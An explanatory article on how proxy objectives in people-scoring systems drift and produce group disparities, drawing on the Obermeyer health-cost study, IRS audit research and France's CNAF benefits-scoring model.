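# How proxy objectives drift in deployed systems that classify people

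## What is a proxy objective, and in what ways can it drift?

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a system predicts or optimises in place of the social goal its owners want it to serve. Welfare agencies, courts, hospitals, lenders and police forces use such systems to score people, and the scores help decide whose benefits inspectors investigate, who stays in jail before trial, which patients get extra care and who gets a loan. These bodies cannot directly measure what they ultimately care about, such as honesty, danger to the public or medical need, so they use something they can count, such as money paid in error, new arrests, hospital bills or missed repayments.

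The proxy can also change after deployment. Target drift is a change in what a deployed system in effect selects people for, whether or not anyone decided to make that change. For example, a fraud score can gradually become a score for poor paperwork, sometimes without any change to the software.

### From goal to action in one invented agency

A hypothetical agency pays housing support to 20,000 households. Parliament wants the money to reach everyone entitled to it and nobody to cheat. No database directly records whether this social goal is met.

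The agency starts with the concept of fraud, which its lawyers define as deliberate deception for gain. This concept already leaves out part of the agency's goal, which also covered people who receive too little.

Payment records contain little evidence of whether a claimant meant to deceive, so the data team has the model predict an overpayment of at least 600 euros instead. This outcome, called the target, is a proxy for deception. Under it, a parent who misread a form counts the same as a claimant who invented a tenant.

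The team trains the model on labels, the recorded outcomes of past cases, which it takes from several thousand closed inspection files. Each label contains what an inspector found and entered, and labels exist only for households that somebody had chosen to inspect. The team uses these labels as a proxy for what was true of all 20,000 households.

The trained model gives every household a score between 0 and 1, which here is an estimated probability of the target. The score reflects how closely the household resembles past files that ended in an overpayment. It is used in place of evidence about this particular household, and there may be no such evidence.

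The agency then sets a threshold and acts on anyone who scores above it. The action is a home visit, sometimes with a freeze on payments until the visit is over. This agency bases the threshold on staffing, not on how much suspicion justifies a visit. Its inspectors can manage 2,000 visits a year, and a threshold of 0.3 yields about 2,000 names. By this point, the agency is treating a place near the top of a list as grounds to suspect someone.

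Real teams build such chains less neatly, and often backwards. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they arrived at their targets. One wanted to predict health complications of diabetes, found heart disease hard to predict, and switched to kidney function because it was more closely related to the biomarkers in the dataset. Another would not proceed with a project unless the model reached 0.7 on AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. The interviewees were more willing to compromise on whether the target captured the idea behind it. This is thin evidence about welfare agencies, because the sample was small and nobody in it was chosen for work on benefits. Still, it suggests that whatever is easy to predict has a good chance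 of becoming the target, a mechanism that would work anywhere.

### Construct validity

At each link of the chain, the concern is what social scientists call construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it names. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought the idea to computer scientists in *Measurement and Fairness*, arguing that many of the harms people attribute to unfair systems come from a mismatch between an unobservable concept and what a developer measured instead.

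They treat validity as a matter of degree, and split it into seven aspects. For the invented agency these become questions an outsider could put to the data team:

- Do the scores look plausible at all (face validity)?
- Does the target cover the whole of "fraud" and nothing else (content validity)?
- Do the scores agree with other, already trusted measures of fraud (convergent validity)?
- Do they also track something they should not, such as disability (discriminant validity)?
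- Do they predict related facts that the model never used (predictive validity)?
- Do they bear out what researchers already believe about fraud (hypothesis validity)?
- What happens to people once the agency uses them (consequential validity)?

The 600-euro target is probably plausible as a measure, but its content validity is poor because it includes honest mistakes and leaves out intention. Consequential validity matters most for drift because it depends on how a measure is used. A score can therefore lose validity when its use changes, even if every number in the system stays the same.

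### Better at the proxy, worse at the goal

Accuracy figures do not show any of this, because the agency computes them against the target. For example, a district might have 1,000 households, of which 100 have an overpayment of at least 600 euros, 20 from fraud and 80 from honest mistakes. The agency can inspect 100 households. It replaces its old model with one that also uses how much a household's monthly earnings vary.

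| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected households with the target overpayment | 40 | 60 |
| of these, fraud | 15 | 8 |
| of these, honest mistakes | 25 | 52 |
| Wrongly flagged (no such overpayment) | 60 | 40 |
| Accuracy on the target, all 1,000 households | 88% | 92% |

Every figure the agency is likely to report has improved, but the number of frauds found has fallen by almost half, and inspectors now spend most of their visits on people who made a mistake. The new input, variable earnings, caused this because it is positively correlated with overpayment but negatively correlated with fraud. People on irregular shifts misreport their income by accident, while people committing fraud in this district invent a steady wage.

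The numbers are invented, but the effect is real. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves that it must occur under certain conditions. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the inputs already in the model and Z a candidate input. Suppose that among people with the same X, Z rises with Y′ and falls with Y, or the reverse. If the prediction is also linear in Z, a model that predicts Y′ will have the same or lower mean squared error on Y when it leaves Z out.

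The main example is arrest as a proxy for crime. Of two people with identical arrest records, the one in the more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If the neighbourhood has little influence on offending, then among people with the same record, living there predicts more future arrests but less future crime.

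They also tested the idea on a synthetic copy of real patient records, using two models that predicted future medical costs. One used 150 predictors, and the other used 128, which excluded past costs and demographics. At every size of care programme, the model with fewer predictors identified more of the patients who went on to have three or more chronic diseases.

This result does not hold when the proxy differs from the true outcome Y only by random noise unrelated to the inputs. In that case, more information helps. An agency usually cannot tell which situation it is in, because it does not observe Y. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate true offending for their analysis of felony cases, and which model was better depended on the assumptions they made.

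### Goodhart's law

Acting on a measure can spoil it further. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" once the authorities lean on it to steer events. The popular wording, which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) repeats, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". ("Target" there means an aim, rather than the outcome a model predicts.)

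*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. In its basic set-up, a regulator cares about a goal G but sees only a measure M, and accepts anything whose M is above some threshold.

- Regressional: M is G plus noise, so selecting on M also selects on noise. Some claimants at the very top of the agency's list are there because of a typing error.
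- Extremal: at extreme values the usual relationship no longer holds. A model built on people with one or two employers gives an enormous score to a temp with twenty contracts.
- Causal: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link. Missing documents used to go with unreported income, until the agency told its staff to fill the gaps themselves.
- Adversarial: other people with other goals respond to the measure. A fraudster who hears that fluctuating income attracts visits reports the same sum every month.

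The regressional effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* examines how the damage depends on the distribution of the errors. With normally distributed noise, the effect is very weak. If the noise instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal G, so that extreme errors are more common than equally extreme values of G, then among the highest values of the measure M, a higher M goes with a lower G. That would be a problem for an agency that acts only on the highest scores. The owner of a score would have to check whether its errors follow this pattern.

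Goodhart's law explains only part of target drift. Regressional and extremal errors can be present at launch, while causal and adversarial effects can build up over time and so shift what a system selects for. But much drift involves no pressure on a measure, as when someone edits a definition or it isn't updated as prices rise.

### Five ways a target can drift

A proxy objective drifts most visibly when somebody rewrites its definition, which tends to leave a dated document. The agency might lower 600 euros to 300, or extend the target from deception to debts of every kind. French family benefits offer a real case of a changing definition. Lamaakal (2026), in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, calls this rule-induced concept shift, in which the stored record stays the same but its correct label changes. If a rule that marks amounts above 5,000 is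 changed to mark amounts above 3,000, only the records between the two thresholds change label. Even changing one digit can relabel a large share of the files.

Prices or laws can also change what a definition covers while its wording stays the same. In 2022, stealing a pair of shoes worth $201 was a felony in New Jersey, which had not changed its $200 threshold since 1978, according to Axios' *As inflation keeps rising, more small-time thefts count as felonies* (2022). A $1,000 threshold set in 1985 would have had to exceed $2,000 by 2015 to keep its value, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Effects of Changing Felony Theft Thresholds* (2017). If the threshold stays fixed as prices rise, a model that predicts felony theft would select people for smaller and smaller thefts. Political scientists call this policy drift, and it happens when no one updates the rule. A new law can also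 change a definition's meaning overnight. If parliament decides that a lodger's rent counts as income from January, a benefit payment that was correct in December would be an overpayment a month later, even though the agency's target still reads "at least 600 euros".

Labels can change even when their definition stays the same. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) calls this annotation drift when staff turnover or a change in the recording procedure causes the same event to be recorded differently. Suppose the agency's inspectors used to record an overpayment once the appeal period had passed, but a new manager wants it recorded on the day of the visit. Debts that an appeal would have cancelled are now recorded as established, and the system is next retrained on data that includes them. The system's own decisions can also change later labels, creating a feedback loop.

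Fourth, the objective can drift when the threshold or the permitted outputs change, even if the model and its labels stay the same. For example, the agency might hire more inspectors and lower the threshold from 0.3 to 0.15. By the model's estimate, each household this adds has at least a 70 per cent chance of having no overpayment of that size. Or an early version of the tool might be able to answer "too little information" and a later release might not, so that recent arrivals with little information on file get a score like everyone else.

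Finally, the score may gain a new use, or more weight as evidence. For example, a supervisor may take a score built to order a queue of visits and tell staff to treat anything above 0.6 as reason enough to stop payment. One data scientist whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed had used pupils' performance on an early software lesson as a stand-in for reading ability, and accepted its flaws because the stakes were low. The same person might have applied a different standard for something like university admissions. Unless somebody reassesses a score when it moves to a harsher use, staff will be relying on a measure that was only judged good enough for the earlier one.

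### Concept drift, a changing population and a bad start

Machine-learning researchers mostly use "drift" for something else, and their vocabulary is not tidy. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) counts any change in the joint distribution P(x, y) of people's characteristics x and the outcome y. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, set out the usual division: either P(y | x) changes, or only P(x) does, which is covariate shift. The narrower sense is the useful one for systems that score people. Concept drift is a change over time in how people's recorded characteristics relate to the outcome being predicted. Frequent moves once went with unreported income, say, and after a wave of evictions they go with being evicted. (For Barboza and colleagues, "target drift" is one type of concept drift, a change in how an outcome's direct causes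 produce it. A lowered threshold or a new use would not count.)

In practice, concept drift and target drift differ in their remedies. If the world has changed and the agency still wants to find the same thing, it should retrain the system. If the target has drifted, retraining makes the system better at a task that perhaps nobody chose. Statistical monitoring does little to distinguish the two. A rewritten definition or a new recording habit alters P(y | x), just as a change in the world would. A lower threshold or a harsher use of the output at first alters neither P(x) nor P(y | x), so a monitor that tracks only those two won't detect either change.

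The population being scored can also change, such as when a new law admits students to the scheme, and this calls for a different response. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) simulated a data stream in which only the population changed. Retraining used 2,000 new labels and raised accuracy from 0.894 to 0.896. Where the new population barely overlaps with the old one, it is impossible to tell from the data whether the old relationship still holds, so Oda recommends collecting more data before drawing any conclusion.

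In practice, different kinds of drift occur together. *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness* (Motta, Li and colleagues) simulates 2,000 records in which age became tied to both income and loan approval. The classifier became less accurate and less fair, and retraining to improve either one made the other worse. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) compares real loans from 2013 and 2016 using the same definition of default. The default rate was 15.6 per cent for the 2013 loans and 23.3 per cent for the 2016 loans. Models trained on the earlier loans ranked the later borrowers about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities were inaccurate, and the data were not enough to determine why. A lender that kept the same model and approval threshold would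 have accepted a different level of risk.

Some proxies are wrong from the first day. Jacobs and Wallach recount a Human Rights Watch finding that Universal Credit, the British benefits system, measured monthly income by adding up the wages received in a one-month window starting from the claim. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result. Shifting the start of the window and checking whether the income figure changed would have exposed the fault. Comparing the system with its launch version would have missed it, because the fault was there at launch.

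## Why do proxies fall harder on some groups from the start?

The fault in Universal Credit depended on a claimant's payday. Many other proxies have errors that differ by group, because the same need or mistake shows up more in some people's records than in others'. A system that uses such a proxy treats groups unequally from its first day, before anything has drifted.

### The access factor

Let N be a person's need for help and M the quantity that a system measures in its place. Suppose that

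M = a × N

where a is an access factor, the share of a person's need that shows up in the measure. The system selects everyone whose M is at least some threshold t, which means everyone whose N is at least t / a. For a group with a factor of 1, the necessary level of need is t. For a group with a factor of 0.8, it is t / 0.8 = 1.25t. People in the second group must be 25 per cent needier before the system selects them, although everybody faces the same threshold and the model may predict M perfectly.

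A shortfall in the measure can reduce the number of people selected by a much larger proportion. Suppose need follows the same exponential distribution in both groups, so that higher levels of need are rarer, but the measure is one fifth lower for the second group at the same level of need. A threshold that admits 3 per cent of the first group then admits only about 1.2 per cent of the second, which cuts that group's chance of help by more than half. A looser threshold that admits 50 per cent of the first group admits 42 per cent of the second, so the problem is worst in programmes that select only a small share of people.

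Scores that select people for suspicion harm a group when the proxy overstates its wrongdoing relative to that of other groups. If frequent checks make one group's offences 25 per cent more visible, its members reach the threshold with 20 per cent less wrongdoing than other people.

### Health costs in place of health needs

Real access gaps are more complicated than a single multiplier, but one well-documented case comes close. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, scores and objective of a commercial product that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The hospital they studied automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and prompted doctors to consider those above the 55th. The programme was for people with complex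 health needs, but the product predicted patients' total medical costs in the coming year.

The researchers linked the scores of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients to their diagnoses, laboratory tests and insurance claims from 2013 to 2015. The scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score. An audit of the label itself would have found this problem, which a check of the scores against costs would have missed.

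The 26.3 per cent gap is close to the 25 per cent that a factor of 0.8 implies. That is partly luck, since a count of conditions is a crude measure of need, but the spending data suggest a similar factor. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The average cost for Black patients was $8,442, so equally ill white patients would have cost roughly $10,200, a ratio of 0.82. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, including transport, jobs, childcare and mistrust of doctors. They also cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor.

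To estimate how many places Black patients had lost because of the gap, the team simulated a fairer list. They replaced white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of the list from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The 46.5 per cent figure is an ideal, because the swaps relied on how ill each patient turned out to be, which nobody knows in advance.

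The team's experiment with replacement labels is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve. The team trained three models on the same patients, without race as an input, and changed only the outcome each model learned to predict. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
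|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The doctors could have corrected the original scores but did so only slightly. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Drawing names at random from patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 per cent, and picking those with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have produced 26.9 per cent.

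When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

This is a large replication, though of a single product. Later work has tended to extend the method. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues reanalysed this case and found that a cost model did better with fewer predictors. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tests AEquity, a tool for spotting biased labels, on public claims data. AEquity could identify the least biased of the same three labels using 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of those available. A hospital could therefore check its label with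 a small sample, but the size of the gap at other hospitals remains uncertain.

### Whom the US tax agency audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, does not record taxpayers' race. To find out whether it audits Black taxpayers more often, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, first had to estimate race for about 148 million returns from 2014. They used each taxpayer's first name F, surname S and neighbourhood G. By Bayes' rule, and on the assumption that these three are independent among people of the same race, the probability that a taxpayer is Black is proportional to

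P(F | Black) × P(S | Black) × P(G | Black) × P(Black)

The assumption is probably false, since relatives often live near one another. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with neighbourhood alone, and the results barely changed.

They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. One method counts each return towards the Black average in proportion to the estimated probability that the filer is Black. It understates the gap if, among people with the same estimated probability, those who really are Black face more audits. The other method fits a straight line to audit rates as that probability rises. It overstates the gap if, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability face more audits. The team checked both conditions on about 2.5 million taxpayers using North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Both held, so the true gap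 should lie between the two estimates.

By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. On the lower estimate, it audited 1.24 per cent of Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent of others. Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. The IRS audited about 3 per cent of Black claimants and 1 per cent of other claimants. It also audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

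The IRS learns about errors only on the returns it audits, so its ordinary audit records cannot show what a different selection rule would have found, a problem known as selective labels. But the agency also audits a random sample of returns for research, and Elzayn and colleagues had 71,878 of these audits from 2010 to 2014. They simulated several rules on the credit claimants in this sample, with each rule selecting 1.45 per cent of claimants, the actual audit rate. Two of the rules used perfect knowledge of what an audit would find, and two used a model's predictions.

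| Rule | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreporting per selected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Largest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Largest true credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Largest predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Largest true total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

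The disparity reverses when the target changes from overclaimed credits to all underreported tax. Credits are often overclaimed because a parent or relative claims a child who does not meet the legal tests. About 27 per cent of Black claimants' returns had this error, compared with 16 per cent of other claimants' returns. The largest amounts of underreported tax come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black. The IRS keeps the details of how it selects returns secret, but according to public documents, its main programme for these audits looks for people who do not qualify for credits. The simulated rule with that aim also produces audit rates closest to the actual ones.

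### Hit rate, revenue and cost

After an agency decides which errors matter, it must still decide what makes an audit worthwhile. Suppose it can audit either a parent with a 60 per cent chance of having overclaimed $1,000 or a builder with a 20 per cent chance of having hidden $20,000 in tax. The probabilities and sums are invented, but the audit costs are rounded from the averages that Elzayn and colleagues give for claimants without and with substantial business income.

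| | Parent | Builder |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding an error | 60% | 20% |
| Expected recovery | $600 | $4,000 |
| Cost of the audit | $23 | $370 |
| Expected recovery per dollar spent | $26 | $11 |

An agency that wants a high hit rate audits the parent, and one that wants the most money from each audit chooses the builder. But an agency with a fixed budget and plenty of similar parents to audit would again choose the parent. These rules all sound efficient, and a manager could switch between them without thinking about race or income.

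In real data, the choice between likelihood and dollars has mixed effects on the racial gap. Elzayn and colleagues trained models to predict whether a return contained an error of at least $100. Compared with ranking by dollars, selecting returns by this likelihood picked relatively more Black claimants when the error was total underreporting, but relatively fewer when it was credit overclaims. The type of error therefore explains the gap much better than the choice between likelihood and dollars.

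Audit costs have a clearer effect on disparities by income. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), which examines IRS audit models across income levels, reports that more flexible models were more accurate but placed even more of the burden on lower- to middle-income taxpayers. Selecting tax filings for the highest return on audit costs concentrated audits almost entirely on lower-income taxpayers, even when the model predicted dollar amounts.

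Moving to total underreporting would be expensive. In Elzayn and colleagues' simulation, the share of audited claimants with substantial business income rose from 3 to 93 per cent, and examination costs rose nearly tenfold. The extra tax found considerably exceeded the extra cost, but with limited staff the IRS would probably have to conduct fewer audits. The researchers mention that the agency responded with a plan to study whether it could audit more business income by mail, which would be cheaper.

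In 2026, the IRS still audited mostly the richest and the poorest taxpayers and was least likely to audit those in the middle, according to Hood (2026), in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*. *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*, from CBS News, reported that the agency had lost thousands of auditors and other staff and that its audits collected $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025. Having fewer skilled auditors could make cheap postal audits more attractive. So could the rise in the rate of improper payments on refundable credits, from 21.9 per cent in 2024 to 26.5 per cent in 2025, according to Cohn (2026), in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*. These figures are not broken down by race, so they don't show whether the racial gap has narrowed.

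### Why poor people are easier to select

People who rely on public support tend to have more government records about them. To check claims for children, the IRS uses birth records, state custody decisions and prison data. It can easily compare a credit claim with several of these files, whereas a builder's cash earnings may leave no official record. More records also create more chances for a mismatch, and the records are sometimes incomplete. Elzayn and colleagues found that the father's details were missing from the birth records of children on 54 per cent of Black claimants' returns, against 37 per cent of others'. The mother's details were missing about equally often in both groups. A father with a valid claim can therefore look suspicious because his details were left off a birth record years earlier.

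The rules for support are also harder to follow. To count for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a child must have one of the listed relationships to the taxpayer, live with the taxpayer for more than half the year and usually be under 19, or under 24 if a full-time student. Further rules decide who may claim when two people qualify. An unmarried partner may help to raise a child and still have no right to claim. French family benefits and many other income-tested schemes also depend on household circumstances that can change during the year. Each condition is another chance to make a mistake. If a claimant has a 2 per cent chance of getting each condition wrong, independently of the others, a form with three conditions will contain an error about 6 per cent of the time, and a form with ten about 18 per cent. A system that looks for errors will therefore flag people with complicated forms more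 often, even if they are just as honest.

Checks on poor people are also often cheap, whereas audits of complex business returns require trained staff and many more hours. In 2014, the IRS conducted 94 per cent of its audits of credit claimants by post. About two thirds of these audits took place before the agency had paid the refund, so the family had to wait for its money. The IRS asks the taxpayer for documents and generally refuses the claim if no answer arrives in time. Low-income households may struggle to understand the letter, find the papers or get expert help. Their silence is weak evidence that a claim was wrong, but it gives the agency its cheapest successful audits.

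These advantages reinforce one another when an agency seeks funding. With good records, strict rules and cheap letters, it can show many detected errors per employee, and it can target poor people again the following year without being hostile towards them.

### Why removing race does not remove the gap

Neither the health product nor the IRS's automated selection used race, but both produced large racial gaps. One explanation is that other inputs carry similar information to race. The more basic problem is that a group's access factor can affect the label or the other inputs, and leaving race out doesn't correct either of them.

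Suppose two patients each saw a doctor four times last year. One has a need of 4 and comes from a group with an access factor of 1. The other has a need of 5 and comes from a group with a factor of 0.8. The label is at fault here, because both patients will probably make four visits again. A model trained to predict future visits therefore has no basis for ranking the second patient higher, whether or not its inputs include the patient's group.

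A model may instead have an accurate label for need and use past visits only as an input. If group is also an input, the model can learn that four visits imply a need of 4 in one group and 5 in the other. If the developer removes group, the model has to give both patients the same estimate, which will be too low for the second. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* hypothesises that this could happen in Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. Removing race from a model could worsen its underestimates for minority patients, the paper suggests, because the remaining variables do not adequately capture how racism has affected their use of healthcare.

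Removing other inputs sometimes does help. Elzayn and colleagues identified six important inputs to their simulated credit model that differed markedly by race. When they retrained the model without them, it performed about as well at the actual audit rate and produced a much smaller racial gap. However, they could identify those inputs only because they had estimated taxpayers' race. An agency that refuses to hold or estimate such data for testing would have trouble doing the same.

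### Is the policy to blame, or the proxy?

A tax agency could argue, with some justification, that its model merely carries out politicians' decision to police credits for low-income workers. In 1997, House Republicans and the Clinton administration agreed to preserve funding for the Earned Income Tax Credit in exchange for tougher enforcement. About 19 per cent of taxpayers claimed the credit in 2014, but its claimants have received 40 per cent or more of individual audits in recent years.

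The IRS audits Black claimants at about three times the rate of other claimants, so this policy doesn't explain the whole racial gap. In Elzayn and colleagues' preferred calculation, Black taxpayers' greater use of the credit accounts for only 20 to 21 per cent of the overall gap. Other reasonable methods give figures from 10 to 57 per cent, so the exact share is uncertain, but a large gap among claimants remains under all of them.

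By a rough comparison, the decision to pursue credit overclaims accounts for a little over half of that remaining gap among claimants. If the IRS had known exactly who overclaimed most, the difference in audit rates between Black and other claimants would have been 1.08 percentage points instead of the actual 1.96. The simulated prediction model produced a difference of 1.75 points, which suggests that prediction errors add most of the rest. The IRS's own risk measure for child claims also made uneven errors. Among claimants whose children did qualify, it rated 5 per cent of Black claimants as high-risk, compared with 3 per cent of others.

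Congress sets the credit's rules and the IRS's budget, and federal law requires the agency to measure improper payments, but Congress does not require it to put credit overclaims ahead of other underreporting. Whether overclaims are a proxy depends on the agency's purpose. If it wants to protect spending on credits, overclaims are close to the actual goal, and critics should challenge the policy. If it wants to collect unpaid tax, overclaims are a poor proxy, because even audits chosen with perfect knowledge of them would each find, on average, less than half as much underreporting as audits chosen with perfect knowledge of total underreporting.

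The same defence is weaker for the health product, although its manufacturer could fairly say that the care programme was partly meant to save money. Such programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Even a hospital that cared only about savings would therefore have had good reason to predict avoidable costs. In Obermeyer and colleagues' experiment, changing only the label to avoidable costs raised the Black share of the highest-risk group from 14.1 to 21.0 per cent.

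## How does the definition of the target change after deployment?

France's family benefits system offers evidence both of a rewritten target and of an old definition left alone while prices and laws moved.

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF) runs the system through local offices, which pay 13.8 million households every month. They pay housing support, child allowances, a minimum income (the RSA) and a top-up for low-paid workers (the prime d'activité). CNAF also scores every household each month, and inspectors use a list ranked by score to help decide whom to check.

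### From fraud to overpayments

In March 2010, the French data protection authority authorised the tool as a means of fighting fraud. By 2018, CNAF was instead training the model to predict overpayments totalling at least 600 euros and lasting at least six months. The version in use since January 2026 has the same target, according to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026). CNAF adds that nearly all its checks look for mistakes in people's declarations, not fraud. The exception is a national unit that pursues serious fraud.

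It is unclear when, or whether, the target moved. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights association, and fourteen other organisations have asked the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, to end the scoring. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique*, filed in December 2025, argues that the tool's purposes have changed since 2010. It also argues, from lists of the variables in the 2010 and 2014 versions, that nobody designed those versions to detect intent. If the second argument is right, the model may never have predicted fraud, and the mismatch with its authorised purpose dates from launch.

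Describing the tool as a measure against fraud still has consequences. According to the claimants, CNAF defends it in court on that basis, and they respond that searching for overpayments is a lesser aim that justifies less intrusion into private life. The French commission on access to documents also accepted the possibility of uncovering fraud as a reason to withhold the code of the version then in use. CNAF published the code of the new version on 15 January 2026. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, it filed a defence five days later that still argued for secrecy.

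### Why overpayments are easier to predict

An inspector can establish an overpayment by comparing what a household received with what it was entitled to. To record fraud, staff must also establish intent, which at CNAF involves a formal procedure.

Overpayments are also much more common. Of 12,000 files that inspectors checked at random, 18 per cent met the target, which gave the modellers about 2,160 positive cases to learn from. Fraud is rarer even among the households that the tool picks out. Inspectors made 166,000 checks from its list in 2024 and classed 7 per cent of them as fraud, or about 11,600. At that rate, the random sample would contain 840 frauds, and the real number is probably well below that, since the tool concentrates on risky files. (The other 93 per cent of checks were not all honest mistakes, because some will have found nothing wrong.)

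The tool still finds a lot of fraud. The checks it prompts make up less than 1 per cent of CNAF's 31.5 million checks but account for 26 per cent of the frauds detected. This comparison somewhat overstates the tool's performance, because 92 per cent of all checks are automatic corrections based on other bodies' data. The tool prompted 46 per cent of home visits, the checks in which inspectors can look most closely.

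The model's training target also leaves out people who receive too little, although CNAF describes its goal as paying the right amount at the right time. The agency's reason is that 60 per cent of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10 per cent of underpayments. It added the six-month minimum to avoid checking households whose overpayments would have been corrected anyway. These reasons make sense for an agency that wants to recover money, but a quarter of the money its checks correct is owed to claimants.

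### The same 600 euros after inflation

When CNAF rebuilt the model in 2025, it considered other targets but kept the old one. It acknowledges that 600 euros is worth less now than in 2018, which widens the population the tool could target.

The size of the change follows from the consumer price index. Going by the annual averages of INSEE, the French statistics office, prices rose by about 17 per cent between 2018 and 2025. A threshold with the same real value would be

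600 × 1.17 ≈ 700 euros

Inflation can also widen the target, because 600 euros in 2025 was worth only about 510 euros in 2018 prices. A household that misreported its income in 2018 and received 90 euros a month too much for six months was overpaid 540 euros, which was below the 600-euro threshold. If the benefit has risen with prices, the same mistake in 2025 comes to about 632 euros, which is above it.

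This need not lead to more checks, because the number of checks depends largely on staffing, but it does change what counts as a success. CNAF plans to monitor several figures, including the share of files that meet the target, which inflation alone will push up. It also plans to calculate the same figures for households drawn at random. Inflation would raise that share too, so comparing the two groups should show whether the model has improved.

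The model's inputs also include amounts in euros. For example, a household's score rises when its average benefits pass 200 euros a month, and again when they pass 1,400. Unless CNAF updates these thresholds, ordinary increases in benefits will raise some households' scores even though their circumstances haven't changed.

### How the model turns a file into a score

CNAF uses logistic regression, a standard method that adds up the effects of a household's characteristics. If p is the probability that a file meets the target, the model has the form

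log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is 1 if the household has a characteristic and 0 if not, and each b is that characteristic's weight, learned from past files. The odds are p / (1 − p). Raising e to the power of a weight gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the weight's characteristic multiplies the odds when everything else is equal.

The scoring system currently uses two sets of weights because France has changed how people declare their income. Since March 2025, and a few months earlier in five local offices, claimants of the RSA and the prime d'activité have received forms already filled in with data from employers and other benefit bodies. One model covers the months before this reform and another the months after. The final score weights each model by the time it covers, so a file scored in March 2026 over the previous 24 months would in most places draw about equally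 on both. The earlier model drops out in March 2027.

| Characteristic | Odds ratio, before pre-filled forms | Odds ratio, after |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits above €1,400 a month (compared with under €200) | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Prime d'activité above €250 a month (compared with none) | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| A child over 19 in the household | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Income at least twice the minimum wage (compared with none) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
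| A legal guardian manages the file | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Repeated downward corrections to pre-filled income | – | 2.9 |

An odds ratio of 2.9 multiplies the odds of an overpayment by 2.9, not the probability, although CNAF describes it as multiplying the risk score by that amount. At a probability of 18 per cent, the odds are 0.18 / 0.82, or about 0.22. Multiplying by 2.9 gives odds of 0.64, which is a probability of 39 per cent. Together, the first three characteristics in the table would raise a household's probability from 5 per cent to about 45 per cent under the newer model.

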